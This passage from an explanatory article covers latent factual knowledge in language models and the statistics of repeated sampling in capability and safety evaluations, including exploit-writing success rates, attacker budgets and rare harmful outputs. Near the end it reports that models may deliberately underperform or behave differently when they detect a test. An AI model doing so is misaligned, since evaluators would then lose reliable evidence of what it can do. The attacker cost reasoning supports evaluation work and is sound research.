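For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it in any sample. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the spouse questions had more than 200 different candidates each on average, and a random ordering of 200 candidates puts a given one first only 0.5% of the time.

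However, the probe can identify the missing answer only if it is already on the list of candidates. The table shows how often different ways of choosing among the candidates gave a correct answer, averaged over the three models.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 21.2% |
| Vote among 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Probe's top choice among the samples | 23.7% |
| Probe's top choice, true answer added if missing | 32.0% |
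| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

Including the true answers would have added 8.3 points. But the probe also chose a correct answer on only about half of the questions where the models' samples contained one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of those correct samples were guesses.

### Whether the probe adds the information

A probe learns from labelled answers, so it might learn something that the model doesn't represent. To reduce this risk, the researchers removed training questions that also appeared in the test set. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that nobody who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. The probe is linear and learned from only 2,000 questions (half as many worked nearly as well), so it had little opportunity to memorise facts about the test questions.

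A probe could also learn to detect easy questions instead of correct answers. The researchers therefore trained it only on questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. K also compares answers to the same question, so detecting easy questions would not raise K.

These precautions make it unlikely that the probe supplied the facts, but part of the gap may still come from differences in how the probe and the model were set up. The probe was trained on 2,000 labelled examples, while the model judged answers from a single prompt, with no training for the task. The added answers also came from a database in a standard form, which the probe may have favoured over the less uniform wording of the model's own samples.

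Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied factual questions on which eight small models ranked some other token above the first token of the right answer. In 27% to 31% of these failures, a probe trained on the models' intermediate states could pick out the right token against up to eight first tokens of answers to similar questions. To check how much of this came from training the probe, they trained a control probe with random answers marked as right. It was right in 10% to 15% of the failures, close to guessing. But three ways of reading the same states agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures, so the evidence for hidden facts in general is better than the evidence that any particular fact is hidden.

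Probes can also succeed for reasons unrelated to a model's private knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's internal states to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. Probes that read a different model's states did about as well, since models tend to fail on the same questions. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, probes that read the model's own states did about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that a false answer based on a strong association passes through nearly the same internal steps as a true one. A probe may therefore detect that the model is recalling something, whether or not it is true.

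### When a model rejects its own answers

A user without access to hidden states can still ask the model to judge an answer. In *Inside-Out*, the model's own judgments gave a higher K than likelihood in every comparison, so asking reveals some knowledge that sampling misses. It also means that models often judge answers they have just written to be wrong.

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*. ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, then marked "7+8=15" as false. On five kinds of task, GPT-4's judgments matched its own answers 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For factual questions, GPT-4 wrote one correct and one misleading answer, and when asked to choose between them, it picked the one it had written as correct 95% of the time. Choosing between two answers is easier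 than ranking one above hundreds of others, so this result does not rule out the gaps reported in *Inside-Out*.

*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared likelihoods with verdicts over whole sets of candidate answers. The small model Gemma-2-2B ranked "fruit" as the most probable word after "Olives are a kind of", but answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The correlation between its likelihoods and its verdicts was only 0.19 across the correct answers to a set of trivia questions.

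The researchers then trained the verdicts to follow the order of the likelihoods, which raised the correlation to 0.57. But the model became much worse at answering the questions. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer is always the most likely, fell from 0.53 to 0.10. Two Llama models didn't show this decline. If the verdicts contain knowledge that the likelihoods lack, training them to match the likelihoods could remove that knowledge.

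A model's agreement with itself is not a sign of accuracy either. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, write something with a stated property and then judge whether it had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then answered it. Models varied widely in how often they agreed with themselves. On medical cases, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that clinicians had identified, even after allowing for the models' scores on a standard medical test.

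Misconceptions that affect both writing and judging may explain part of this result. The evidence is limited because it rests on differences between ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept.

### Facts that appear in the right context

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested for unstated facts without using hidden states, so they could include leading commercial models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the original text up to the point where each fact appears. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could complete the sentence, or answer a question placed there, in more than half of its gradable responses. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction. For example, a question in one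 direction might be where the band Oasis played its first gig, and a question in the other might be which band played its first gig at that club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34%. Part of this difference comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, and as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, 99% of facts would count as encoded and 66% as known.

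GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when questions followed the direction of the original text and 74% when they reversed it. Reversing multiple-choice questions made no model noticeably worse, so the models could evidently recognise links they had trouble producing. When reasoning-trained models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, even though the questions needed no deduction.

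### Reinforcement learning on direct recall

Training can also bring out facts that a model rarely states. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three models to answer factual questions briefly, without written reasoning. The only reward came from a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, which judged each answer right or wrong. The researchers removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, so that the models were not tested on answers they had been taught. The table gives accuracy before and after training, in per cent.

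| | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The average relative gain over all twelve results is 27%, or 36% without SimpleQA. A vote among 32 samples from the untrained models added little, as expected when the correct answer is in the minority. Raising the number of votes to 64 made no meaningful difference.

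Some of the measured gain probably comes from clearer wording. People checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after it. The judge model accepted 14 more of the later answers (59, up from 45), but people marked only 8 more as correct (64, up from 56). The judge never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 11 correct ones from before training and 5 from after it. The samples are too small to show how much of the overall gain this explains.

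#### Which answers training recovered

Yang and colleagues drew 128 samples per question before training and counted the correct ones. They then took the questions on which the original model's greedy answer was wrong and checked how many the trained model got right. On Natural Questions, the results were:

| Correct answers in 128 earlier samples | Questions repaired |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6% to 13% |
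| 9 to 16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

In the last row, most samples were right but the greedy answer was wrong, which resembles the DIVIDED case. The first row contains answers that never appeared in the samples, although an answer with a probability of 0.005 would be absent from 128 samples about half the time.

With one or two attempts, the trained models did as well as the original models did with 16 or 32. The gap was much smaller at 256 attempts, when the original models could usually produce the same facts. Most of the gain therefore came from raising the probability of answers that the original models already gave occasionally.

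The researchers also trained separate copies of the model on different kinds of question, with the same number of questions for each. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone gave 83% of the full gain. Questions with 3 to 64 correct samples gave 70%, and those with 65 or more gave 31%. These figures add up to 184%, so the models must have learned much the same thing from different questions.

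Models can learn from questions like these because training samples 40 attempts at each one, five in each of eight passes. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.005, 1,800 such questions would produce about 360 correct attempts, even if the probability never rose. Since the test covered other facts, the models must have learned something general, such as how to phrase an answer or which of several candidates to prefer.

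#### Why SimpleQA did not improve

SimpleQA's questions are deliberately difficult, and the original models answered only about 4% to 5% of them correctly. Yang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement mainly to sparse rewards. Even if the models had a 4% chance of answering each question correctly, 82% of groups of five attempts would contain no correct answer to reward.

Sparse rewards are probably not the whole explanation. Correct answers were also very rare at the start of training on the never-sampled questions from the other datasets, but training on them still worked well. Models trained on those datasets also improved on one another's questions, but not on SimpleQA. If the models had stored the SimpleQA facts and only needed to recall them better, some of that improvement should have carried over. These small models more likely never learned most of the facts, or learned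 them too weakly.

### What a failed search leaves open

If a model fails to state a fact in a thousand attempts with the same prompt and decoding settings, it rarely states the fact under those conditions, but it may still have learned it. A probe or the model's own judgment may be enough to identify the fact in a list. The model may also state the fact when given the original context, or give it as its first answer after training on unrelated questions.

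Probes and verdicts need the true answer among the candidates, so they suit someone who already knows a fact and wants to find out whether the model can recognise it. For example, a developer could check whether a model has retained private information, which Gekhman and colleagues warn could surface unexpectedly. Someone who does not know the answer would get more from training the model or improving the prompt.

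If sampling never produces the correct answer, that is some evidence that the model doesn't know the fact. On Natural Questions, the models still got at least 87% of such questions wrong after training, and the SimpleQA results hardly changed. The evidence is stronger if the model also fails to complete the fact in its original context and cannot tell the true answer from plausible wrong ones.

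## Capability evaluations that sample once

Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per question in their search for unstated facts. Developers and governments usually draw far fewer when they test what a model can do. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* that most evaluations judged a single output per question. A test with one attempt can easily miss a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computers, if the model succeeds only once in 50 attempts.

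### What a greedy answer measures

When the single output is the greedy answer, each question counts as solved or unsolved, regardless of its success rate p under sampling. The RARE case scores zero, the same score as a problem the model could never solve.

Greedy decoding can also make a model look better than it is. Song and colleagues compared it with untruncated sampling at temperature 1 for seven models. They drew 128 samples per question on GSM8K and HumanEval, 32 on MMLU-Redux (a corrected part of MMLU) and 16 on AlpacaEval 2, in which another model judges answers to open-ended requests. The last column gives the gap between the best and worst of these runs.

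| | Greedy | Average sample | Best run minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, HumanEval | 89.6 | 84.1 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, HumanEval | 58.5 | 31.8 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | 83.5 | 72.0 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU-Redux | 47.8 | 50.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8 | 29.2 | 2.8 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling at temperature 1 on most benchmarks, with the largest gaps in programming, where one stray token can break a program. Sampling did better on AlpacaEval for nearly every model. The decoding method could also change which model scored higher. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical requests, Qwen2-7B was slightly ahead of Llama 3 8B with greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but behind it with sampling (16.1 to 18.4). The comparison with temperature 1 favors greedy decoding, however, because sampling at a lower temperature often recovers much of the lost accuracy.

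On one GSM8K question, Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was correct, but 89% of its 128 samples were wrong. A boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes, and the question is how many he can miss before the cost exceeds $10 per class. The answer is four, because six classes at $10 make $60. The greedy output reached four by subtracting the $6 price of a class from the ten classes, which makes no sense, but it still earned full credit.

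Models that reason at length can do worse with greedy decoding because they get stuck in loops. When such a model returns to an earlier point in its reasoning, greedy decoding tends to make the same choice again. In a controlled search task in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), accuracy was 44% with greedy decoding and about 99% at the positive temperatures tested. The effect was smaller for a version of Qwen3-32B with weights compressed to 2 bits. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a temperature of 0.6 raised this model's accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% and cut the share of looping answers from 28.8% to 18.0%. Developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

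In other evaluations, the choice between greedy decoding and sampling makes little difference. *EVALOOOP* (2025) scored the programming robustness of 13 models on a measure with a maximum of 10, and the average was 6.38 with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested models on 60 questions each and found that sampling slightly helped one small model and slightly hurt another. The accuracy of sampled answers can therefore be higher or lower than the greedy score, and the greedy score does not show how often a model would correctly answer a failed question on a retry.

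### What zero successes rule out

Suppose an evaluator samples 100 attempts at a task and all of them fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a run of failures would still occur 5% of the time. For n failures, it is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 100 failures, the upper limit on p is 3.0%. At that success rate, the chance that another 1,000 attempts would all fail is about one in ten trillion. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one success in 1,000 further attempts if p is at its upper limit.

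| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on p | At least one success in 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |

The limit is a worst case, and p may well be zero. But an evaluator who wants to rule out success by someone who can try many times has to make far more attempts than that person. To show with 95% confidence that 100 attempts have less than a 10% chance of producing even one success, the evaluator needs about 2,800 failures in a row.

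Testing more tasks doesn't solve this problem. If a model fails 50 different tasks once each, its average success rate on them is below about 6% with 95% confidence, but its success rate on any particular task could be as high as 95%. This matters because someone planning an attack needs only one task that works. With 100 failures at each of the 50 tasks, the upper limit on the average falls to 0.06%, but the limit for any particular task is still 3%.

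The limit also applies only to the prompt, tools, decoding settings and attempt length used in the test. A better prompt may raise p well above the limit.

### What a success costs

A success rate is easier to compare with an attacker's means once it has a price. If an attempt costs a dollars to generate and b dollars to check, the expected cost per success is

(a + b) / p

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends this measure, which came from the security company Irregular. In practice, evaluators divide the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. AISI's attempts at hacking tasks cost about $10 each on average, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt.

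At that price, 100 failed attempts cost $1,000. Those failures are consistent with a success rate of 3%, at which a success would cost about $340 on average. The price of an attempt cancels out, so a long run of failures that costs S dollars in total cannot rule out an expected cost per success of about S/3. An evaluator would need to spend roughly $300,000 without seeing a success to show that an ability costs at least $100,000 per success.

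Checking an attempt can cost more than generating it. If each attempt costs $10 and has a 2% chance of success, a success costs $500 on average when checking is free, and $50,500 when each attempt needs a $1,000 laboratory test.

The cost per success also depends on the token limit for each attempt. With a low limit, few attempts have time to succeed, so each success is expensive. With a very high limit, much of the money is spent continuing attempts after a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell and then rose as the limit increased, as they had expected. An attacker on a tight budget should therefore set the limit where the cost per success is lowest.

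A success rate averaged over tasks can give the wrong estimate of how many tokens a success takes. AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If every attempt used its full allowance, these rates would imply an average of 40 million tokens per success with short attempts and 167 million with long ones. The estimate for repeated short attempts is right if each task has a 5% chance of being solved on every attempt. But if the model always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the others within 2 million tokens, repeating the short attempts would not solve any more tasks.

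### One ability, three scores

Which score matters depends on what the user can do after a failure. For example, a model might write a working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break into a computer, in 2% of its attempts, at $10 per attempt.

An attacker who has a copy of the target software can test each exploit on it and keep the first that works. The right score is therefore pass@k, where k is the number of attempts the attacker's budget allows. A budget of $1,000 allows 100 attempts, which gives an 87% chance of at least one working exploit.

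An attacker without a copy has to choose an exploit some other way, so the right score is accuracy after selection. Suppose another model judges the exploits and accepts 90% of those that work and 5% of those that don't. As in the earlier fallible-verifier calculation, only 27% of the accepted exploits work. A vote would do worse, because most of the attempts are wrong.

A third attacker cannot select among samples and has one attempt before the defenders notice. The right score for this attacker is pass@1, which is 2%. If the plan needs a different exploit to work on the first try on each of three machines, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that the plan succeeds is 0.02³, or eight in a million.

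| Attacker | Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Can test 100 exploits on a copy | Pass@100 | 87% |
| Picks with a fallible judge | Accuracy after selection | 27% |
| Uses the first exploit, once | Pass@1 | 2% |
| Needs three first-time successes | Reliability (pass³) | 0.0008% |

Pass@1 can be the wrong score even when an attack's last step is irreversible, because the attacker may be able to rehearse on a copy of the target. If the copy matches the target closely, an exploit that worked in rehearsal will probably work in the real attack. An evaluator therefore has to consider whether the attacker can rehearse, as well as whether the real attack allows a second try.

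The budget matters just as much. If p is 0.05% instead of 2%, a $1,000 budget gives a 5% chance of a working exploit, while a $100,000 budget gives a chance of more than 99%.

### Longer attempts and more attempts

An evaluation can use extra computation to run each attempt longer or to make more attempts. A longer attempt gives an agent more time to explore and correct mistakes, which can raise p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. More attempts raise k, the number of attempts, but don't change p. If a task takes at least 30 million tokens and each attempt is limited to 2 million, p is zero, and so is pass@k for every k.

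McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), researchers at AISI and two universities, measured both effects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks: FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs), Terminal-Bench (command-line work), HealthBench Hard (medical questions) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert questions in many subjects). They also reused results from two sets of hacking tests, which brought the number of models to 12.

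Each model ran five times on every task under each of two conditions, with up to 999 submissions per run. In one condition, each submission returned whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned. In the other, each submission returned only confirmation that the program had saved the answer. When a conversation grew too long, the program replaced the earlier part with a summary. It ended a run early if another model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

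The table shows average gains in percentage points. The first column of results compares the full token limit with the upper end of what published evaluations usually allow. The next two compare all submissions in a run with only the first.

| | Token limit per run | Longer than usual | More submissions, no feedback | More submissions, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | +11.7 | +5.3 | +7.5 |
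| HLE | 5 million | +11.9 | +9.3 | +25.2 |
| HealthBench | 10 million | +0.3 | +12.7 | +15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | +0.3 | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 10 million | +1.3 | +8.4 | +12.4 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the starting token budgets were already large. Evaluations of Terminal-Bench, for example, already allow up to about 7.3 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath gain varied widely between models and was measured on only 12 problems.

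Feedback made a statistically clear difference on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro. A model that learns its answer is wrong can keep searching instead of settling on it. Such feedback is realistic for an attacker who can see whether a break-in worked, but not for someone who asks an expert-level question because they don't know the answer.

McFadyen and colleagues counted even a run without feedback as successful if any of its submissions was correct, so someone would still have to pick out the right one. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers and the rates did not fall.

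#### One long run against ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of its token allowance. A task counted as solved if any run solved it.

| | One long run | Ten short runs | Allowance at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
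| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |

Short runs helped most on HLE and HealthBench, where a model answers without tools. On the other three benchmarks, a model has to do a lot of work in each run before it can answer, so splitting the allowance helped only near the top of the range. Newer models also benefited less, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run.

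The comparison probably favours the short runs. On HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of the runs without feedback ended because the model was repeating itself. A single long run therefore often left much of its token allowance unused, and ten short runs could use more tokens in total.

Noise in the grading may also account for part of the gain on HealthBench. The model that graded the answers was noisy, and a run counted as a success if its best answer scored at least 0.38 out of 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the noise cancels out because errors in both directions were about equally common, but taking the best of many scores still favours upward errors.

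#### Hacking tasks

Long attempts made the clearest difference in hacking. In each of the 71 small tasks in AISI's suite, a model has to find a secret string by breaking into a system. McFadyen and colleagues compared ten models on the suite, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks were solved only with more than 10 million tokens. No model completed a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

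A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which distorts estimates of how long a task a model can handle. AISI estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models, this length rose from about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the higher limit, so progress over the past year looked about 60% faster.

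These studies still leave out very rare successes. When McFadyen and colleagues counted which tasks newer models had become able to solve, they required success in at least two of five runs, to exclude luck. A task that a model solves in 2% of runs would meet that requirement only 0.4% of the time.

### Official guidance and published practice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), in January 2026. The draft describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft lists the number of trials per question as a setting and treats the choice mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It also notes that assessments of serious risks may look at a model's best or worst behaviour instead of its average.

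The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they use five per task in their own work. Five runs are enough to show whether a model is erratic on tasks it often solves, but they usually miss rare successes. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, there is only about a 10% chance that five runs will include a success.

In a second document, AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. More trials per question can make estimates of accuracy on the wider population more precise.

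The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published guidance in 2026. Its *Best Practice* recommends several trials per question but sets no minimum. Pass@k, a majority vote and the average over trials measure different things, so the guidance also recommends that evaluators choose the one that fits their purpose and report it. It mainly covers simpler tests than the long agent tasks in AISI's study.

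The guidance also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show abilities it doesn't show under default settings. Evaluators should try prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results on another. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%. If their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 59% on average on 100 questions by luck alone. On new questions, that prompt's expected score would be 50%.

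Taking more samples cannot correct for a model that deliberately underperforms. The guidance warns that models may behave differently when they detect a test, possibly without mentioning it. If a model fails on purpose during tests, even 10,000 failures put no upper limit on its success rate elsewhere.

Developers' reports often omit the number of attempts. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources on their seven benchmarks, including papers, leaderboards, launch posts and system cards (documents in which developers report a model's test results). Of these, 34 did not give the number of independent runs per task and 42 did not give a token limit. The table shows some examples.

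| Document | Benchmark | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card | Terminal-Bench | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 announcement | Terminal-Bench | 5 to 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro model card | SWE-Bench Pro | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking system card | HealthBench | not stated |
| Kimi K2 Thinking release | HLE | 8 |
| Grok 4 launch post | HLE | 4 |

Developers can use a handful of runs to make an average score more stable, but a handful of failures is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model that fails five times in a row could still have a success rate of 45%.

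### Rare harmful outputs

The same arithmetic applies to rare harmful outputs, such as instructions that a model should have refused to give. Here the number of attempts is the number of requests the model will receive. If one in a million responses to some kind of request is harmful, ten million such requests will produce about ten harmful responses. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million safe responses in a row.

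In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sent a model each safety-test prompt 100 times. The share of unsafe or otherwise failed responses was 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1, so lowering the temperature reduced failures only slightly. In a second experiment, Broadwater compared four models using 20 to 100 responses per prompt, depending on the temperature. Models that looked similar with three or fewer responses per prompt had noticeably different failure rates with more responses.

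An average failure rate of 5.5% can describe a model that fails 5.5% of the time on every prompt or one that always fails on 5.5% of prompts. Sampling three responses per prompt would reveal every prompt the second model fails on, but for the first model, it would show no failures on a given prompt 84% of the time. With 100 responses, that chance falls to 0.3%.

Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples underestimates risk. Few samples do miss some of the prompts that can produce a failure, but even one response per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate if the test uses the same settings as the deployed model.

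The best measure again depends on the harm. If one failure is enough to cause it, as when someone repeats a request until the model stops refusing, the tester needs the chance of at least one failure in k attempts. If each harmful response does separate damage, the expected number of failures, k × p, where p is the chance of failure on each attempt, is more useful because it keeps growing with k even when the chance of at least one failure is close to 100%.

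### Objections to repeated sampling

#### Cost

At $10 per attempt, attempting each of 100 tasks once costs $1,000, and attempting each 100 times costs $100,000. The Network's guidance leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

An evaluator who only needs to know whether a model can do a task at all can avoid much of this cost by stopping at the first success. Suppose the model solves 80 of the tasks in two attempts on average and fails the other 20 on all 100 attempts. The evaluator then makes 2,160 attempts, which cost $21,600.

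However, stopping at the first success gives a poor estimate of the success rate. If p is 10% and the evaluator divides one success by the number of attempts it took, the result averages 26%. To estimate p, the evaluator should make a fixed number of fresh attempts.

#### Comparability

A score that depends on the number of attempts, the token limit and the feedback is harder to compare than a single greedy score. Pass@k can also rank models differently at different values of k, and Hariri and colleagues found that its rankings take more samples to stabilize than rankings by average success rate.

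But a fixed setting can also be unfair, for example if a prompt suits one model and not another. The Network's guidance recommends always grading outputs the same way, but letting prompts and settings differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. Evaluators could also publish the number of attempts and successes for every task, along with the limits on each attempt. Readers could then calculate average accuracy, or pass@k for any k up to the number of attempts.

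#### Overstating ordinary use

Most people take a model's first answer, so a high pass@100 could give them too much confidence in that answer. It can also overstate the model's ability, because each attempt gives the grader another chance to accept a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues checked the model that graded HLE against two stronger ones and found that it had accepted one of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, and with independent errors, it would wrongly pass about 5% of unsolved questions after 100 attempts. One error is too few for a precise estimate, and at the upper end of the 95% interval, an error rate of 0.26%, it would wrongly pass 23%.

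This effect stays small with at most ten attempts, as in the HLE results. Evaluations with hundreds of attempts need an exact checker or someone to review the successes by hand. For ordinary users, the report should put the first-attempt score next to the score from multiple attempts. The exploit model's entry would then read "2% on the first attempt, 87% within 100 attempts when the user can test each one".
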